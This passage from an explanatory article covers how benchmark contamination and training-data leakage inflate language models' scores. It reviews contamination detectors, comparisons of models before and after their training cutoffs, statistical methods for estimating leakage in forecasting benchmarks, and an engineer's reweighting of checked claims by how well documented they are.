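The methods so far assume that a model behaves differently with texts it was trained on. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that ordinary post-training can remove much of this difference while preserving much of the increase in the model's score that came from training on those texts.

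One study used six tests of mathematics and science. In one run, a model with seven billion weights was fine-tuned on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of every test question with a worked solution. It averaged 53.3% on the tests, compared with 42.5% for a model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. The study included no attempt to detect the contamination in the first model.

For the detection experiments, Wang and colleagues contaminated models with half of each test and kept the other half for comparison. In one experiment, they fine-tuned an ordinary model on the leaked questions, then gave it a short period of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on unrelated questions. In another, they took four models that could already reason at length and trained them on the leaked questions as a final step. The table gives the AUCs of five of their ten detectors, averaged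 over the six tests.

| Detector | Ordinary model, after fine-tuning | Same model, after reinforcement learning | Four reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a second model | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.52–0.66 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.55–0.63 |
| Min-K% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.55–0.62 |
| Ratio to compressed length | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.49–0.53 |
| Completing the question | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50–0.57 |

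Most of the detectors test whether the model is more confident on leaked questions than on others. They worked fairly well before reinforcement learning, but as the training continued, those that use only the model's own probabilities fell close to chance. Detectors that prompt the model to complete a question, or that check whether its answers vary less than usual, did little better than chance even before reinforcement learning.

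The leaked questions still raised the model's score after the evidence of the leak had disappeared. After reinforcement learning, the model averaged 45.6%, against 40.5% for a model with the same training but no leaked questions. This advantage of 5.1 points was down from 8.8 points before reinforcement learning, so some of the benefit was also lost.

Wang and colleagues trace the effect to *clipping*, a common safeguard that limits how much any one update can change the model. In their analysis, clipping causes confidence to rise more on unleaked questions than on leaked ones, which narrows the gap between them. When they switched clipping off, the AUC of the token-probability detector fell by 2 points instead of 14.

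The four reasoning models also became more confident on both halves of the tests, though they had trained on only one half. Their scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points. They seem to have learned ways of solving such problems as well as particular answers, so some of the gain may be real skill, but someone looking for contamination would have found almost no sign of it.

These models had at most 14 billion weights. Two of the tests had only 30 questions each, so individual results are noisy. Detection worked better outside mathematics and science. On questions about subjects such as health, history and law, the token-probability detector still had an AUC of 0.89 after reinforcement learning. In two of the reasoning models, its AUCs were 0.70 and 0.76. The engineer's statements about densities and bridge failures require little reasoning, so they may be more like the questions about health, history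 and law.

### Exposure and its effect on scores

Experiments by Wang and colleagues show that exposure can raise a model's score a lot and leave little evidence. When the questions are already easy for the model, even obvious exposure adds little to the score.

Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination added 3 to 5 points to MMLU scores, depending on the subject area. They calculated this by multiplying the models' accuracy by the share of questions flagged in the web search and by a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than by comparing scores with and without exposure. For science and engineering, this gives 0.74 × 18.1% × 0.4, or 5.4 points.

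The answer depends almost entirely on which detector's result is used as the middle number. The same formula would give about 21 points with the 72.5% from the hidden-text tasks and an accuracy of 0.74. Both detectors examined the same 513 questions, and neither measured how the models would have done without exposure.

### What remains hard to detect

Nearly every method is less reliable when the evidence has been paraphrased. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes exact membership in the training data as a blurred target, partly because a lightly edited training text may keep all its information but no longer match. The engineer wants to know whether any document gave the model the density, not whether it trained on one particular data sheet. A method that tests one text at a time can't rule out that some other document did.

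Secrecy about training data limits what people outside the company can check. A developer could search the data on request and publish the counts without releasing the text, which would at least show whether a particular figure appeared. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers release copies of a model from several stages of training. Testers could then examine the model before reinforcement learning obscured the signs of contamination. Neither step would help much if the developer did not cooperate.

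The hardest case to detect is a claim whose parts appeared only in separate training documents. One article might report that an element in the engineer's alloy forms a protective film in seawater, and another, about a different alloy, might report that such films break down where two metals touch. Together, the articles could support a prediction about her alloy, even though no document mentions the alloy or the answer. A phrase search and a document count would both return zero, and there would be no original text for the model to complete.

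A tester who found both articles still could not tell from them whether the model had combined the two facts. The small models that Dai and colleagues trained often failed to do this. Researchers could retrain a model without the two articles and see whether its answer changed, but retraining a leading model would be far too expensive, and they would first have to guess which of its billions of documents mattered.

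## Estimating how much familiarity adds to measured accuracy

Even if the engineer could sort her 100 statements perfectly into familiar and unfamiliar ones, she would not know how many of the model's 90 right answers were due to familiarity, because it might have worked some of them out anyway. To estimate the effect, she would need to know how well the same model would have done if it had not been trained on the relevant documents. For claims about dated events, researchers usually compare a model's accuracy on events before its training cutoff with its accuracy on later events, which it should not have read about.

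### The same model before and after its cutoff

Two fact-checking studies made this comparison for GPT-4o and got opposite results. Yang and colleagues found that its score fell from 70% on claims from before 2024 to 49% on claims from 2025, and all seven models they compared did worse on the newer claims. Saju and colleagues found that its accuracy rose from 73% on claims published before its October 2023 cutoff to 80% on later ones. Of the four models with known cutoffs that they tested, three did better on the newer claims and one stayed level. Because other models mostly followed the same pattern as GPT-4o within each study, the disagreement probably comes from the claims and the scoring, not from GPT-4o.

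Yang and colleagues used the same dates for every model, though the models' cutoffs differ. They also let models answer "unknown", and GPT-4o did so for 7.5% of the older claims and 29% of the newer ones. If those answers were marked wrong, part of the fall in its score reflects caution. Caution is unlikely to explain all of it, because GPT-4o also fell from 0.41 to −0.02 on another measure, for which random guessing scores zero.

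In the other study, GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of claims, and its accuracy was measured only on the rest. If it declined more of the hard claims published after its cutoff, its accuracy on the remaining newer claims would rise. Saju and colleagues add that a new claim can concern an old event, that developers may have trained the model further after its stated cutoff, and that models may judge claims partly by their wording. The newer claims may also have been easier. For GPT-3.5, the odds of a correct verdict rose by about 10% with each later year of publication, after controlling for language and type of claim.

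The cutoff itself is uncertain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes an August 2024 version of GPT-4o that could not identify a meeting when asked when Presidents Biden and Xi had met in 2023. When its instructions gave November 2023 as its cutoff, it gave the right date, 15 November, though its stated cutoff was in October. The answer may have been a guess, because news reports in October had already discussed a visit. In *OracleProto*, a framework for testing forecasts of past events, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) treat the stated cutoff as a working approximation and score each model only on questions with a forecasting date on or after it.

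The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose a tester in 2025 reuses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester can mark the question in 2025 only if she has already died. A model that knows the test takes place in 2025 can therefore infer that the answer is "no". *Pitfalls* found that this kind of reasoning could settle at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another.

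### Better on older questions, without having seen the answers

A model's training data describe the months before the cutoff in detail, but that information becomes outdated. Training data with a December cutoff may include the candidates in a January election but not those in an election the following autumn. Zhang and Stadie separate this effect of recency from skill and from leakage of the outcomes.

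To see how large the effect of recency could be, they used questions from four public forecasting sites and measured how much each model improved on the human forecasters there:

score = (crowd forecast − outcome)² − (model forecast − outcome)²

If the crowd gave an event a 60% chance, the model gave it 70%, and the event happened, the model's score is 0.16 − 0.09, or 0.07.

Four of the five leading models (GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6) scored 0.044 to 0.061 higher on the older half of the questions than on the newer half, though all the outcomes came after their cutoffs. The fifth, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, small enough to be due to chance. But it had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered only a few months. When Zhang and Stadie compared all five models over the same few months, every gap was between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was statistically significant.

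The size of the gap thus depended on how long a period the questions covered. Recency would explain this. Changes in the questions or the human forecasters over the longer period could also explain it, and neither explanation involves leakage.

### Why more questions would not help

Zhang and Stadie's proof that scores alone can't reveal the inflation holds even if the tester also knows the dates and difficulty of the questions. Let *m* be a model's average Brier score on questions of a given difficulty and date, and *m₀* the score it would have had using only legitimate information. The inflation, *B*, is the average of *m₀* − *m* over questions that resolved before the cutoff. The proof assumes that leakage never makes the average score worse and that it stops at the cutoff. Then all the data can establish is that

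0 ≤ *B* ≤ average of (1 − *m*) over questions before the cutoff

Suppose that, without leakage, the score before the cutoff would have been *m* + *t*(1 − *m*), where *t* is any number from 0 to 1. Leakage of *t*(1 − *m*) then lowers it to the measured score, *m*. When *t* is 0 there is no leakage, and when *t* is 1 the model would have been completely wrong every time without it. Every value of *t* fits the same forecasts and outcomes, so adding more questions improves the estimate of *m* but does not rule out any value of *t*.

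If a model's average Brier score on the older questions is 0.10, the inflation from leakage could be anywhere from 0 to 0.90, though the upper end is implausible. If we assume that without leakage the model would have done at least as well as always answering 50%, which scores 0.25, the upper limit falls to 0.15. This is more reasonable, but the assumption comes from outside the test, and the inflation could still be anything from zero to more than half of the score the model would have had without leakage.

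Equal scores before and after the cutoff do not show that a model is free of leakage. Suppose the older questions were harder, so that a model without leakage would have scored 0.20 on them and 0.15 on the newer ones, where lower is better. Leakage that improved the older score by 0.05 would make the two scores equal.

### How much a faint memory is worth

A model may absorb evidence about an outcome without remembering the outcome itself. To estimate what this is worth, Zhang and Stadie suppose that leakage pulls the honest forecast, *h*, a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome, *y*:

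forecast = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*

Subtracting *y* from both sides gives the remaining error:

forecast − *y* = (1 − *w*)(*h* − *y*)

Let *b₀* be the honest Brier score, (*h* − *y*)². With leakage, the Brier score is (1 − *w*)² × *b₀*. The improvement due to leakage is the difference:

*b₀* − (1 − *w*)² × *b₀* = *b₀* × *w*(2 − *w*)

Suppose a model with no information from later articles would have given an event a 30% chance, and the event happened. Its squared error would be 0.7², or 0.49. If the model has picked up enough from later articles to move its forecast halfway to 100%, it gives 65% and its squared error is 0.35², or about 0.12. That reduction of about 0.37 is 75% of the 0.49 reduction it would get from remembering the outcome perfectly. Moving only 30% of the way would still give 51% of that reduction. Squaring penalises large errors much more than small ones, so the first part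 of the move reduces the score most.

If a model would have forecast 90% without leaked information, remembering the outcome perfectly would have improved its score by only 0.01. Leakage matters most for surprising outcomes that the training data covered well. A few of these can inflate a score more than many predictable events, so the share of leaked questions is a poor measure of the inflation.

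Plain accuracy does not square errors, so it lacks the extra benefit that squaring gives a faint memory. If a model would solve a problem with probability *p₀* without remembering the solution, and reproduces a memorised solution with probability *w*, its accuracy rises by *w*(1 − *p₀*). For example, a model that would have solved 60% of problems unaided and remembers half the solutions gains 20 percentage points, half of the possible 40. Like the Brier formula, this one assumes that leaked information never misleads the model.

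### Measuring leakage with help from outside the scores

Zhang and Stadie estimate leakage from the jump in a model's Brier score at its training cutoff. They assume that leakage stops at the cutoff, while performance without leakage changes gradually over time. The size of any sudden worsening at the cutoff therefore measures the leakage. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

A jump in accuracy at the cutoff measures the effect of leakage only on questions that resolved just before it. To extend the estimate to older questions, a tester has to assume how accuracy without leakage would have changed over the earlier period. The jump can also underestimate the effect, because the training data may include few articles about the last events before the cutoff, and because polls may already have made the result of an election just after the cutoff obvious.

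Another solution, called difference-in-differences, is to compare the model with a "clean" model that could not have seen the outcomes. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while the clean model scores 0.17 and 0.20. The first model's score gets worse by 0.08 and the clean model's by 0.03, so the estimated inflation is 0.05. Adding this to 0.12 gives an adjusted score of 0.17 on the older questions.

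The calculation uses only changes in the two models' scores, so the clean model may be better or worse overall. But the estimate is valid only if, without leakage, both scores would have changed by the same amount on the same mix of questions. If the clean model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the other model's benefit from it will look like leakage. For one Qwen model, replacing GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the comparison raised the estimated inflation from 0.020 to 0.055, though neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

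### Planting a leak of known size

To test these methods on a case where they knew the correct result, Zhang and Stadie trained each of two copies of a Qwen model on 95 million more tokens, including invented news articles about 988 forecasting questions. One copy saw articles that stated the outcomes, and the other saw the same articles with the outcomes removed, so both received the same recent background. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 articles.

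The leaked articles improved the Brier score by about 0.01 with one article per question, 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. Scores did not differ significantly on questions with no leaked articles. The formula predicts a larger gain on harder questions, and with 64 articles the score improved by 0.128 on the hardest fifth and 0.010 on the easiest fifth. But the formula overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, because the model moved only about 16% of the way to the truth on them, compared with about 50% on easier ones.

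A tester who knew nothing about the planted articles would have found a jump of 0.052 at the artificial cutoff. The copy without the outcomes had a jump of 0.012, which was not significant. So the method detected the leak at the right date, but the jump was about twice the average inflation of 0.024 on the 988 questions.

A side effect of the training explains part of the difference. The outcome was "no" for 83% of the questions, and the model learned to lean towards "no". This did little harm on questions from before the cutoff, where "no" was usually right, but it made the model worse on later questions, where "yes" was right about 36% of the time. The jump therefore combined a gain on old questions with a loss on new ones. Zhang and Stadie think the narrow set of articles probably exaggerated this effect. Even so, a jump in a commercial model may not exactly equal the amount by which leakage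 raised its score.

### What the methods found in current models

Zhang and Stadie compared DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with two models that had later cutoffs and found no significant jumps. But the smallest jump they could reliably have detected ranged from 0.053 for GPT-5.5 to 0.111 for Kimi K2.6. The planted leak produced a jump of 0.052, so the test could have missed a leak of that size in any of the four.

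GPT-5.5 could also be compared with two related models that had forecast some of the same questions before the outcomes were known, so those forecasts could not contain leakage. Compared with them, GPT-5.5 had a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). The jump was only 0.034 in the comparison with the two later models. Those models' training data ran to January 2026, so they may have learned many of the same outcomes, which would hide some of GPT-5.5's leakage.

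The result is based on 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after it. Such estimates are noisy, with jumps of up to 0.048 in size at dates with no cutoff, but the interval for GPT-5.5 lies above 0.048. Zhang and Stadie describe GPT-5.5's jump as a sign of contamination near the cutoff and do not use it to correct the model's overall score.

They applied the matched-model method to five models, with GPT-5 as the clean comparison. All five had done better on older questions, but none showed significant inflation after the adjustment. MiniMax-M3's advantage on older questions, for instance, fell from 0.039 to zero. Two of the estimates were significantly negative, perhaps because GPT-5 benefits more from recency than those models do. Such overcorrection can hide real leakage. The test could reliably detect inflation only above a threshold of 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model.

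These results suggest that many apparent signs of leakage in current forecasting scores are due to recency. The scores may still contain leakage that is too small for these tests to detect but large enough to change the ranking of two similar models.

### Do forecasts succeed where the model can recall the outcome?

Comparing periods ignores differences between questions from the same period. In finance, *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) estimates how well a model recalls each outcome, then tests whether its forecasts are more accurate where recall is stronger.

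The researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.3 a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They added the probabilities it gave to "up" and "down" to get a recall score between 0 and 1. The prompt contained no news, so any confidence about the direction had to come from training.

In July 2020, for example, the photography company Kodak announced a government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose by about 318% at one point the next day. Given only the company's name, symbol and the date, the model put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999. If the model then predicts a rise when shown the headline about the loan, the prediction may come from memory.

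Gao and colleagues put the recall score into a regression, which estimates how each quantity relates to the next day's return:

return = *a* + *b* × forecast + *c* × recall + *d* × (forecast × recall)

*b* measures how well forecasts predict returns when recall is zero, and *d* measures how much that changes as recall increases. Under the conditions of the proof, a positive *d* is a sign that memorised outcomes have affected the forecasts.

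For dates within the training period, a one-step improvement in the forecast, such as from neutral to positive, was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. An increase of one standard deviation in recall raised that difference by 0.067 points, or about a third. When the model predicted companies' investment spending from earnings calls, the same increase in recall strengthened the relationship between forecast and spending by about 12%. For dates after the model's cutoff, recall fell almost to zero, and its added effect, *d*, was no longer statistically significant in either case.

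The fall in recall at the cutoff is good evidence that the recall score measures exposure. The loss of significance in *d* is weaker evidence, because if recall is nearly zero for every date, a regression has little variation from which to estimate recall's effect. Headlines may also predict returns unusually well on heavily reported days, which would make *d* positive even if the model used no memory. The test takes little compute and needs no access to the training data, but it does require token probabilities. It estimates how the forecasts' predictive power varies with recall, not how many points to subtract from an accuracy score.

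### Reweighting claims that have no date

Copper's melting point has no outcome date, and people recorded it long before any model's cutoff. To estimate accuracy on undocumented claims that also lack an outcome date, the engineer could instead sort her checked claims by how many documents support each one. She could measure the model's accuracy at each level, then average those accuracies, weighting each by the share of uncheckable claims she expects at that level.

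Zhang and Stadie make a similar adjustment when they compare two models on the same mix of questions. Here the mix consists of levels of documentation. The calculation extends the two-class average of familiar and novel claims:

estimated accuracy = sum over levels of (share of unchecked claims × accuracy on checked claims)

Suppose the engineer counts documents in an open text collection, in place of the model's secret training data. The figures below are invented, but they add up to her 90 right answers out of 100.

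| Supporting documents | Checked claims | Right answers | Accuracy (95% interval) | Expected share of unchecked claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 50 | 49 | 98% (90–100%) | 10% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 30 | 28 | 93% (79–98%) | 20% |
| 1 to 50 | 15 | 11 | 73% (48–89%) | 30% |
| None | 5 | 2 | 40% (12–77%) | 40% |

Her estimate for unchecked claims is 0.1 × 98 + 0.2 × 93.3 + 0.3 × 73.3 + 0.4 × 40, or about 66%, which is 24 points below the model's record. To find the standard error, she squares each share, multiplies it by the variance of the accuracy at that level, adds up the results and takes the square root. The standard error is about 9.5 points, which gives a rough 95% interval of 48% to 85%.

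The documents may not account for all 24 points, because well-documented claims could also be easier for other reasons, such as being about simpler materials. The estimate also assumes that checked and unchecked claims at the same level are equally difficult.

### Where the reweighting breaks down

The five claims without documents account for about 86% of the variance in the estimate. People mostly check claims by looking them up, so undocumented claims will usually get the fewest checks, although they may matter most. If the engineer checked 45 more undocumented claims and the model again got 40% right, the margin of error would fall from about 18.5 points to 9. Looking up 45 more well-documented claims would barely change it.

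Those 45 claims would have to resemble the ones she can't check, so unpublished corrosion measurements would be more useful than newly invented sums. Even those measurements might be easier to predict than the results of thirty years' exposure.

Difficulty can vary within the other levels too. The engineer could divide each level into easy, medium and hard claims, but this would spread 100 checks over 12 groups and leave some empty.

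Errors in the counts are another problem. Her search may have missed documents for some claims in the bottom row. The model may be more accurate on these claims than on truly undocumented ones, which would make its accuracy at that level look too high. An open collection may also lack handbooks that the developer bought.

The mix of unchecked claims is the most arbitrary part of the calculation. The engineer could improve her guess by listing the next 50 questions she wants to ask and counting the documents that mention both the alloy and the property in each question. She could not count only the documents that state the right answer, because she would not know it yet. She would have to count documents for her checked claims in the same way. This would estimate the mix for her own questions, but another engineer, or the same engineer two years later, might ask about much less documented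 materials.

### Reporting a range

The 66% estimate depends heavily on a guess and on five claims, so reporting it as a single figure would make it look more precise than it is. The engineer could instead report how the estimate changes with the assumptions.

She could start by assuming nothing about accuracy on undocumented claims. With the mix in the table, the three documented levels contribute 50 percentage points to the model's accuracy on unchecked claims. Undocumented claims make up 40% of the mix, so they add between 0 and 40 points, depending on how many the model gets right. Its accuracy on unchecked claims is therefore between 50% and 90%.

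She might narrow the range by assuming that the model is no more accurate on undocumented claims than on those with 1 to 50 documents, which lowers the upper limit to 80%. The assumption is plausible for densities and corrosion rates, but it would be wrong for sums, or for a subject where the few existing documents repeat a mistake.

The following table applies the same calculation to three possible mixes. The shares are in order from the most documented level to the least.

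| Mix of unchecked claims | Estimate using all four levels | No assumption about undocumented claims | Undocumented claims no more accurate than those with 1 to 50 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 30%, 25%, 15% | 82% | 76–91% | 76–87% |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 66% | 50–90% | 50–80% |
| 0%, 5%, 15%, 80% | 48% | 16–96% | 16–74% |

These ranges leave out sampling error. Accounting for the small number of checks at the documented levels widens the middle mix's range from 50–90% to roughly 44–97%.

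The engineer can still make some decisions with a range this wide. If she needs answers that are right 99% of the time, the model's record does not support relying on it for this mix of claims. If she only wants suggestions for which samples to test first, 44% may be good enough. For standards in between, she would have to check more undocumented claims.

Each figure is also an average over a mix of claims. The claim that her alloy will not crack belongs to the undocumented level, where her only evidence is two right answers out of five.
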